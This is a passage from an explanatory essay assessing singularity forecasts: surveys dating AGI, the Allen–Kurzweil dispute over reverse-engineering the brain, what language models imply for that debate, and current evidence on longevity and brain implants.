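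Four years later Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's published data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had misread a column labelled "expert authority", one of eight that recorded how a forecaster had reached a date. The column marked dates that rested on an expert's opinion alone, so an expert who offered a model or an argument went into the non-expert group. Good, Kurzweil, Brooks and Moravec each appeared in both groups, though such repeats made up only a little over a tenth of the data.

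Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were very sparse. Still, the groups look quite different, and the people who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest. That could be because they knew more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

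Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title as Grace's, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had shared their data. He argued that their broader case against trusting experts' dates survives, because experts still disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychologists have found that expertise is hard to develop in conditions like these. That seems right, but the claim that experts do no better than laypeople is appealing for skeptics to repeat, and for four years it was based on a misread column, so criticisms of forecasters need checking as much as forecasts do.

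### The dates people give now

AI Impacts runs the largest series of surveys. It asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In December 2024 it invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and analysed 1,580 replies. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the combined answers gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2042.

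The expected wait for human-level AI in these surveys has fallen from 45 years in 2016 (a date of 2061) to 38 in 2022 (2060), 24 in 2023 (2047) and 18 at the end of 2024 (2042). Critics of AI forecasting joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away, but if that were true of these surveys, the wait would have stayed the same. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an earlier survey that first appeared in short form in 2014, had already given dates similar to those in the latest one, with even odds at around 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075.

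The researchers' date has been unstable, but it hasn't kept getting later. It moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the questions were nearly identical, but the organisation had widened its sample from two venues to six, which may explain part of the change.

The researchers may also have been too cautious. Respondents in 2023 thought AI would need 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. If the proof stands, and a joint effort with a person counts, the estimate was about 24 years too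 long.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives a later date than AI Impacts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's panel, which includes computer scientists, economists and technologists who answer questions every month. In results published in June 2026, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, was 2047. Both dates assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80 percent.

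The newest survey has much earlier dates but a far smaller sample. Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five. The middle respondent therefore expected AGI between 2029 and 2031. Even if the sample were random, the 22.3 percent figure could easily be wrong by eight points.

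Metaculus lets anyone submit forecasts. In July 2026, its users' combined forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first "general AI system".

| Who answered | Event | Middle date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| The same survey | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
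| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, published June 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 users, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 users, July 2026 | First "general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Cybernews, 103 researchers, October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029 to 2031 |

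### Why the dates disagree

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Metaculus's weaker question requires a single system that passes a fixed set of tests, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Its stronger question adds a robot that can assemble a model car. Kurzweil's date of 2029 also assumes a demanding definition, since *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him saying that AI will then "do everything that any human being can do". On AI Impacts' similar definition, the researchers' date is 13 years later than his.

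The wording of a question can affect forecasts even when the definitions should lead to consistent dates. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could take over every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but AI Impacts' respondents put it 56 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to be inconsistent, but the two groups can't both be right. AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the gap is so large. For now, it appears that a different question could easily have produced a date decades later than 2042.

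The date also depends on who is surveyed. AI Impacts drew its sample from people who had published at academic venues, where leading AI companies now publish less, so those companies' staff are probably underrepresented. If they resemble the AGI researchers in Armstrong's regrouped data, including more of them would make the date earlier. The earlier date wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, since people at AI companies have reasons to believe their work will succeed soon.

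Analysts then have to turn the answers into a single date. Each person in AI Impacts' surveys gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose three people put the chance of AI by 2040 at 90, 40 and 30 percent. The average is 53 percent, so an analyst who averages probabilities will report a date before 2040. But two of the three think AI will probably come later, so the median of the three people's dates is after 2040.

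The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is easy to misread because it is the date by which AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving, assuming it arrives before 2100. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80 percent, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40 percent. The overall chance would reach 50 percent after 2050, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent.

The 40 percent is approximate, because multiplying two medians may not give the median expert's view. For example, three experts might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80, 50 and 95 percent, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 30, 50 and 80 percent. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But multiplying each expert's two figures gives 24, 25 and 76 percent, with a median of 25 percent.

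### Dates that move

Between August 2025 and July 2026, Metaculus's date for weakly general AI moved later, although measured AI capabilities rose. The date can move later without forecasters losing confidence in AI or changing their minds about how fast it is improving. Someone who always sees a 25 percent chance of the event in each coming year will always give a date about two and a half years away, when the cumulative chance reaches 50 percent. People may also have lost interest in the tests that define the event, in which case a system could be able to pass all of them without anyone arranging the trial.

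The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had shifted from 2027 to 2028 before the group's scenario came out in April 2025, though he still considered 2027 the most likely year. In December the group published a new model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

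Newspapers reported that the prediction had slipped. Tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, which follows a story in the *Guardian*, gives the early 2030s for autonomous coding and about 2034 for superintelligence. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the group complained that the *Guardian* and other papers had compared its old most likely year with its new median. These can be far apart in a single forecast. For example, someone who gives 20 percent to 2027, 15 to 2028, 10 each to 2029 and 2030, and the rest to later years has 2027 as the most likely year and 2030 as the median. The complaint is fair, but the group's dates did also move later, by a little according to Kokotajlo.

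By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had again moved its dates slightly earlier. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a 2026 paper, cites the group's November update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. That same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on real work. Forecasters should revise their dates when they get new evidence, but this group moved its date by several years and back within about eighteen months, so its latest date deserves a wide margin of error.

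### From AGI to a singularity

The dates given for AGI are not dates for a singularity. Kurzweil, for example, puts the singularity sixteen years after human-level AI. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3 percent of researchers thought AGI already existed, but only 5.9 percent thought the same of superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human experts.

AGI could arrive without setting off Good's intelligence explosion if the returns to research proved too low. The explosion could also begin before AGI, if AI became good enough at AI research while failing at other work. That is why the AI Futures Project forecasts an "Automated Coder", which it defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system might be bad at law or medicine. In the Cybernews survey, more researchers thought recursive self-improvement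 had already arrived (26.2 percent) than thought AGI had.

A date for AGI says even less about when people could merge with machines, since that depends on medicine too.

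## Brain research and the dispute between Paul Allen and Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil expected the software for human-level AI to come from reverse-engineering the brain. The Scientist's *Speaking of Science* quotes his prediction that researchers will have modelled and simulated every region of the brain by 2029. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later founded a brain research institute in Seattle, challenged this in MIT's magazine *Technology Review* in October 2011. He wrote the article with Mark Greaves, a computer scientist who worked for him. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine the following week.

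### The missing software

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) use "singularity" for the point at which increasingly smart machines surpass all human abilities. They think it might happen one day, but long after Kurzweil's date of 2045. Their main argument is about software. Kurzweil had conceded in 2001 that fast hardware isn't enough, so the dispute is over how soon anyone can write the software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) identifies three ways to create it in Allen and Greaves's article: researchers could work out scientifically how the brain thinks, copy a brain, or build an equivalent from scratch.

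Allen and Greaves doubt that anyone will understand the brain by 2045, because discoveries don't arrive on schedule. One of their examples is the discovery of neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to rewire itself, which led scientists to revise ideas they thought were settled.

They don't think copying a brain would avoid the problem. They point out, in a comparison quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight. An engineer also has to know how the parts work together, and simulating a brain requires the same knowledge of its neurons.

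On building AI from scratch, they pointed to how narrow the programs of the day were. A chess program couldn't use its skill at other games, and a medical program full of facts about the body couldn't work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. They suggested this was because AI researchers had mostly built systems for narrow subjects and hoped to combine them into something general, whereas children pick up general knowledge of the world first and add special subjects later.

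Allen and Greaves describe an underlying "complexity brake", in which scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories the deeper they go into a natural system. In *The Complexity Brake*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes the passage that applies this to the brain. A computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, but evolution and experience have refined each of the brain's circuits individually, so the brain gets harder to understand as researchers learn more about it. Kling thinks the same is true of cancer and macroeconomics.

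Whether the brake delays Kurzweil's schedule depends on how fast the difficulty of the research grows compared with the power of the tools. The neurologist Steven Novella had made this comparison a year earlier, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He noted that the last tenth of the human genome was about as hard to read as the first, so better machines completed the sequencing ahead of schedule. But he suggested that in some fields each further 1 percent of progress might be ten times as hard as the one before. If tools doubled in power every year, each percent would then take a little over three years, and thirty percent would take a century.

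Novella meant the tenfold figure only as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. AI Impacts similarly criticizes Allen and Greaves for giving no measure of how fast brain science is progressing or how much work remains. Without those measures, slow progress can't show that researchers will miss a particular date.

Novella's own example also ended up counting against the complexity brake. He cited speech recognition, Kurzweil's speciality, as a field where gains in accuracy were getting smaller, which was fair in 2010. Developers then switched to large neural networks, and in 2016 Microsoft's researchers reported a system that transcribed telephone conversations about as accurately as professional transcribers. Kurzweil's account of computing relies on this kind of switch from one technology to another.

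### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, first complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, then addressed the science. Allen and Greaves had pointed out that the law of accelerating returns isn't a physical law. In a passage reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), Kurzweil compares it to the laws of thermodynamics, which predict how a gas behaves although nobody can predict the path of a single particle. He argues that the overall trend in technology is likewise predictable even though individual projects are not. The comparison is weak because physicists can derive a gas's behaviour from the motion of its many particles, but nobody has a comparable derivation for technology, where researchers copy one another and compete for the same money.

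In the opening reprinted in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil recalls that critics had been telling him since 1999 that software was "stuck in the mud". He answered with figures from a report to the American president. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 of the speedup, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

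Planning software became 43,000 times faster between 1988 and 2003, so software was clearly improving. But the planning problem stayed the same, and everyone knew what a correct answer looked like. Allen and Greaves had asked for software that could do new kinds of thinking, which the speedup did not demonstrate.

Kurzweil replied that if every circuit in the brain were unique, its design would fill hundreds of trillions of bytes, but the genome holds only tens of millions. He concluded that the brain must be built by repeating a fairly small number of patterns, including about a billion pattern-recognising units in the cortex. Learning adds a great deal of further information, he wrote, but AI systems can learn too. The science writer Matt Ridley, reviewing the 2012 book in which Kurzweil repeated this argument, found the argument persuasive.

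### How much a genome can specify

Kurzweil's estimate starts from the three billion base pairs of the human genome. Each pair is one of four possibilities, or two bits, which gives a total of roughly 800 million bytes. Much of the sequence is repetitive, so he thinks compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes. He assigns half of that to the brain and equates it with a million lines of code.

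The brain has around 100 trillion connections. Listing the target of each one among 100 billion neurons would take about 37 bits per connection, or some 460 trillion bytes, about 18 million times Kurzweil's figure for the brain's share of the genome. So the genome can't contain a wiring diagram, and Kurzweil never thought it did. In *One Half an Argument*, an earlier reply to Jaron Lanier on Edge, he wrote that the genome specifies processes that begin randomly and then organise themselves.

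The biologist PZ Myers attacked the argument in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* in August 2010, after reading a press report of a talk by Kurzweil. Myers called the claim that the brain's design is in the genome "utterly false". He argued that genes supply molecular tools, and that a brain develops as cells interact with one another and with their surroundings, in ways that biologists mostly don't understand.

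One of his examples was RHEB, a protein active in the brain. It has 184 amino acids, and Myers calculated that Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12 bytes of code. But biologists had to do experiments to learn that RHEB helps to regulate cell growth through its interactions with other proteins, because they couldn't read this from its sequence. (The 12 bytes are a little unfair, since the savings from compression come mostly from repeats elsewhere in the genome. Without compression the protein's sequence takes 138 bytes, which still don't explain what it does.)

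Kurzweil responded that Myers hadn't attended the talk and had relied on mistaken press accounts. He had predicted that scientists would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one. He had cited the genome only as evidence that the brain's design was simpler than people supposed, not as a way to reverse-engineer it. Novella accepted this correction, which disposes of the charge that Kurzweil hoped to compute a brain from gene sequences. But Kurzweil still maintained that the genome limits the amount of information in the brain's initial design, so a substantive disagreement remained.

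Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, replied that the amount of information at the start of a process doesn't limit how much the process adds later. Counting the transistors in a processor, for example, doesn't show how much code an operating system takes. The comparison works well for memories and skills, which come from outside, but Kurzweil had already conceded those. It works less well for the brain's initial layout. If a genome could build that layout with no input except the laws of chemistry, the genome and those laws would together completely describe it, however intricate it looked. Similarly, a few lines of code can generate the endless, random-looking digits of pi.

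Novella, who sided mostly with Myers, denied that any such layout exists. In his view there is no brain "prior to its interaction with the environment", because the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself and the language areas need exposure to language. A living cell also has to read the genome. A programmer who wanted to run Kurzweil's 25 million bytes would first have to write the cell and its chemistry, which the million lines of code leave out.

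Even if the estimate is right, the argument has another gap, because a short description can be very hard to find. Someone shown a thousand digits from the middle of pi, without being told what they were, might never guess the rule that produced them. So the genome's small size is some evidence that a compact recipe for a brain exists, but hardly any evidence that people will have worked it out by 2029.

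The two sides also disagreed about the cortex's repeated units. Myers agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said that each of its pyramidal neurons is unique and that the differences matter. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* gives a physical reason, which is that each neuron has its own arrangement of the tiny molecular channels that produce its electrical signals.

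Artificial neural networks show how both descriptions could be true. Every unit in a typical layer follows the same formula and starts with random settings. Training then gives the units different settings, and the network depends on those differences to work. A simple, repetitive design can therefore end up with billions of distinct parts. But copying a working network requires its settings as well as its design, so the repetition saves less work than Kurzweil implied.

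### AI without a theory of the brain

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are closest to what Allen and Greaves called building an equivalent from scratch. Building them does not require a theory of how people think. Most use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Developers split a huge amount of text into words and fragments of words, called tokens. The model starts as a set of random numbers and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training program checks which token came next, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion of these numbers and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Developers then train such models further on people's ratings of their answers and on problems with answers a computer can check.

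In 2020 OpenAI's researchers also reported that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By their formula, halving the error takes about a million times as much computing. That requirement slows progress, but developers could overcome much of it with cheaper chips and bigger budgets. Allen and Greaves had treated hardware and software as separate obstacles, but training turned out to be a way of using more computing power to produce better software. On this point the evidence favors Kurzweil, who had always given the most weight to the price of computing.

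Language models badly weaken the claim that nobody can create the necessary software without a deep understanding of cognition. Ordinary chatbots can now explain why a tightrope walker needs good balance. *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a LessWrong post about the article, had objected that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence, and suggested that an AI able to make the tightrope inference would probably not be far from full human ability. Developers also ended up following the order of learning that Allen and Greaves had noticed in children, with general knowledge first and specialised training afterwards. Allen and Greaves diagnosed the problems with AI in 2011 well, but they didn't expect anyone to fix them so soon, or without help from brain science.

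Their forecast hasn't failed, since 2045 is still far off. Language models might yet reach a limit that only a better theory of cognition can remove. But anyone who makes the argument now has to name an ability that AI can't acquire without such a theory, whereas in 2011 it was enough to point out how narrow existing programs were. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* went further than Allen, warning that building networks of simulated neurons and vastly expanding them would be a dead end that wasted many billions of dollars. AI companies have since expanded far cruder networks than the post described, with much better results than it predicted.

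None of this confirms Kurzweil's claim that reverse-engineering the brain would lead the way. Neuroscience did give AI some early ideas: Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based their artificial neurons on real ones in 1943, and later image-recognition networks drew on studies of the visual cortex in cats. But nobody developed the transformer by modelling a region of the brain, and neuroscientists don't know whether brains use anything like backpropagation, the standard method of working out how to adjust a network's numbers. Kurzweil can point out that in his 2011 reply he wrote more modestly of "biologically inspired methods" and admitted that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into the brain, but that is a retreat from saying that brain models would supply the software.

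Lincoln Cannon may have come closest to anticipating language models. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, a reply to Allen posted on 13 October 2011, before Kurzweil's, Cannon argued that people can build intelligence without understanding it. However, he expected them to do it by scanning and simulating systems they didn't understand, whereas language models came from training.

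The genome argument looks a little stronger in hindsight. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published a program called nanoGPT that defines a language model in about 300 lines of code and trains it with about 300 more. The smallest of OpenAI's GPT-2 models it reproduces has 124 million adjustable numbers. So a short set of instructions can produce something very complicated if it has enough to learn from. But the 600 lines also rely on large software libraries and advanced chips, much as a genome relies on a cell, and researchers took decades to find the method.

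Myers had called predicting a protein's shape from its sequence an unsolved problem and "an essential first step" towards simulating a brain from the genome. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many proteins' shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods do. It had been trained on known structures, without a full theory of how proteins fold. Myers was right in his safer, formal prediction that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive all of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence.

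### What neuroscientists understand now

Allen and Greaves's argument has held up better on the brain itself. Researchers can observe far more of it than they could in 2011. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, they can record tens of thousands to millions of neurons at once in small animals, about a hundred times as many as 25 years ago. But recording more neurons does not necessarily mean understanding the brain. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of Allen's brain institute, made this criticism in a review of Kurzweil's 2012 book. He wrote that data about the brain grow exponentially while understanding grows less than linearly, according to Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*.

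Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* discusses a calculation by Koch that suggests why. Ten parts can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and if each group might behave differently, a researcher must test all 1,013. A thousand parts can form about 10^301 groups, which no improvement in laboratory equipment could make manageable. Modularity reduces the number. If the thousand parts fall into a hundred modules of ten, there are only about 101,000 groups inside the modules, plus any interactions between modules. Kurzweil's billion repeated units would be modules of this kind, so the disagreement depends largely on how self-contained the brain's parts are.

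Results from 2025 offer some support to each side. In April an international project that included the Allen Institute published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, together with recordings of activity in many of its neurons. Neurons that responded to similar sights tended to connect with one another. Kurzweil's argument depends on general rules like this one, though it describes a tendency and doesn't determine individual connections. In September the International Brain Laboratory, a group of collaborating research teams, published recordings from more than 600,000 neurons in 139 mice that turned a small wheel to report where a pattern had appeared on a screen. Activity related to movement and reward appeared almost everywhere the researchers looked, and signals related to the mouse's choice were also widespread. This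 supports Allen's side, because it will be hard to understand such a brain one region at a time.

Even complete data might not be enough to understand the brain. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated processor from an early video game machine. They knew all of its connections and could record every transistor. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that only *Donkey Kong* needed. This could have been mistaken for a discovery, but engineers already knew that no transistor is dedicated to a game. The methods revealed some structure but not how the chip processes information.

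Language models present the same difficulty on a larger scale, even though their developers have a perfect record of every number inside them. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps one of the company's Claude models used to add numbers and plan rhymes, but said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is probably the best evidence yet for the complexity brake as a claim about understanding, but it is also evidence that people can build a very capable system before they understand it.

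Some neuroscientists doubt that anyone will ever fully understand the brain. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain*, one of the twelve researchers says that people will never know when they have succeeded. Kurzweil's forecast has a related problem when he promises only the brain's "basic principles", as in his reply to Myers. Novella noted that someone could then declare success at almost any time. The version in *The Scientist*, which has every region modelled and simulated by 2029, is much easier to check, and neuroscientists are far from achieving it.

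## Laboratory evidence on merging people with machines

Kurzweil predicts that people will merge with machines. They would have to live long enough, and devices would have to read signals from huge numbers of neurons and send signals back. He expects these devices to be robots the size of blood cells that will link the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to remote computers and later copy a person's mind.

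He gives a date for each step. NAB Amplify quotes an essay for *The Economist* in which he expects that between 2029 and 2035 people with healthy habits will reach "longevity escape velocity", when medicine lengthens life as fast as they age. He puts the link to remote computers in the 2030s, the same decade he gave in Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013). In his 2024 book he expects robots to copy the contents of a living brain in the early 2040s, and the full merger by 2045.

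He also expects AI "replicants" of people in the late 2020s. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes him saying that his early attempt at one, based on his father's writings, was "a little bit like talking to him". A replicant imitates a person's outward behavior without using data from their brain, so its success would be little evidence that people can merge with machines.

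### Living long enough

*Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (Nautilus, 2024) reports Kurzweil's claim that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. The claim isn't absurd if longevity escape velocity is close. Accidents would still kill people, but someone who kept the death risk of a healthy young adult, roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, would have a 38 percent chance of surviving another 970 years.

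Escape velocity looks far away. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that "we're adding almost a half a year every year" to life expectancy, but Luu puts the real gain at the time at 0.2 years per year in the United States, 0.3 worldwide, and only 0.1 in groups that already lived longer. Much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up, which each country can do only once.

Kurzweil gives a still lower figure in the *Economist* essay, where the average American or Briton gains six to seven weeks a year. That is about an eighth of a year and a quarter of his 2001 figure. To reach twelve months by 2035, the gain would have to grow eightfold in nine years. In 2001 he described longer life as one of his exponential trends, but by his own numbers the gain has shrunk.

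Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel reported in 2002 that women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest had risen at a nearly constant rate of about three months a year since 1840. In 2024, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied the countries where people live longest, along with Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990. They thought it unlikely that more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men would reach 100 unless medicine slows ageing itself.

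In a 2025 study of 23 rich countries, José Andrade and colleagues compared life expectancy across generations instead of calendar years. Among people born between 1900 and 1938, each year's newborns could expect to live 0.46 years longer than those born the year before, which is close to Kurzweil's half a year. But much of that improvement came from saving infants and small children. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the researchers forecast gains 37 to 52 percent smaller, and they expect none of those generations to live to 100 on average.

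All these forecasts extend past trends, so they can't rule out a treatment for ageing that nobody has invented yet. Kurzweil argues that AI will produce one. He told Science Friday that researchers had worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins before AlphaFold 2 predicted those of 200 million. The predictions are less exact than he says, but they help researchers look for drugs. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug it designed with AI, in 71 patients with a lung-scarring disease. After twelve weeks, lung capacity had risen slightly in patients on the highest dose and fallen in those on a placebo.

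That is evidence that AI can speed up drug discovery, but a drug for one disease does little to raise the average lifespan. Demographers have estimated that curing every cancer would add only about three years, because people who survive one disease of old age soon get another. Even a drug that slows ageing would need trials, and proving that it adds ten years to the lives of fifty-year-olds would take decades unless regulators come to trust a simulation or some earlier sign that it works. Kurzweil is counting on simulations, but nobody has one of a whole human body that could replace such a trial.

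### What brain implants can do

The best result so far for a brain-computer interface comes from a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting, and a language model turns the sounds into words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

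He used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, compared with about 6 using a mouse controlled by head movements. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99 percent of words right. It was less accurate in ordinary conversation, where it got 53 percent of sentences completely right at the first attempt, though he rated 92 percent at least mostly correct after making some corrections.

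After 19 months, more than 90 percent of the implant's electrodes were still picking up signals from neurons. But wires run through the man's skull to a cart of computers, and his carers need about 20 minutes to set up the system each day. He can't use it away from home. As Card and colleagues say, nobody knows yet how well it would work for other people.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, has a wireless device with 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects the company's own figures. By January 2026 it had 21 participants, some of whom typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Several controlled a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, about as well as an able-bodied person with a mouse. According to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026), by November the company had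 more than 30 participants and permission from the US regulator, the FDA, for a "pivotal" trial in people with ALS. A pivotal trial is meant to supply the evidence for approving a device. The FDA has not approved the implant itself, as Silverman points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026).

Electrode counts can be misleading because not all implanted electrodes work. Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient's brain implant is partially 'retracted'* reports that some threads slipped out of the first participant's brain within weeks. The magazine's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports that Musk later said 10 to 15 percent of the first participant's electrodes were working, or about 100 to 150 of the 1,024. About 400 worked in the second participant. Neuralink says it has since improved the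 signal in 18 of the next 20 people.

Some of the improvement in these systems comes from the users. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes a paralysed man who typed by attempting finger movements. With practice, his typing speed rose from 30 or 40 characters a minute to 110 (about 22 words), although the researchers didn't change the decoder's design.

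The largest published safety record comes from BrainGate, an American research trial that has run since 2004. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026) review it along with smaller studies in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*. Over a combined 12,203 days, 14 BrainGate participants had 68 device-related problems, six of them serious. That is about two problems per person per year, and one serious problem per person every five or six years. Half of the problems were skin irritation and similar changes around the incision or the connector, and nobody had an infection inside the skull that required treatment in hospital.

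People can also come to depend on an implant that later stops working for them. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht who used an implant on the surface of her brain for almost seven years. For more than three of those years it was her only way to start a conversation. She eventually lost reliable control of it, although the researchers found no technical fault.

Sending information into the brain is much cruder than reading it. Over periods of two to ten years, researchers have delivered more than 170 million pulses to the touch areas of five people's brains, producing sensations in their hands. On 53 occasions, a sensation continued after the stimulation stopped, once for nine and a half minutes, but none was painful. In a European trial published in 2025, most people with a common form of blindness who received a light-sensitive, 378-pixel chip under the retina could read letters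 again.

### Restoring an ability or raising one

Everyone in these trials had lost an ability that the implant was meant to restore. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe vision loss. According to Contrary Research, the company plans to explore enhancement once it has shown that the implant is safe. No current trial tests whether an implant can make a healthy person more intelligent.

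Communicating at 56 words a minute changed the life of a man who could otherwise manage six. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives a speed of about 160 for ordinary conversation, so a healthy person would communicate faster by talking. Brain surgery is a reasonable risk for someone who can barely communicate, but it is much harder to justify for someone who can already use a phone.

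A faster brain-computer link might not help healthy people much either. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, argued in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether typing, talking or playing video games. Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, claims in its *Clinical Study* that its implant carried more than 200 bits per second in preclinical tests. If Zheng and Meister are right, a person couldn't produce deliberate messages fast enough to use all of that capacity.

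Kurzweil could answer that he wants to add to the neocortex so that some thinking happens outside it, not just to send messages faster. But the existing trials are even less relevant to that goal, because today's implants mostly read areas that send commands to muscles or stimulate areas that receive touch and sight. To extend someone's thinking, an implant would have to exchange signals with the areas in between, and nobody knows what those signals should be.

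There are a few hints that merging people with machines might be possible. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford decoded words that people only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy. In 2018 researchers in North Carolina and California recorded the brain patterns that accompanied successful memories in epilepsy patients, then stimulated the patients' brains with similar patterns. Their scores on memory tests improved by about a third. This is the closest result yet to raising a mental ability, but the study was small and many epilepsy patients already have memory problems.

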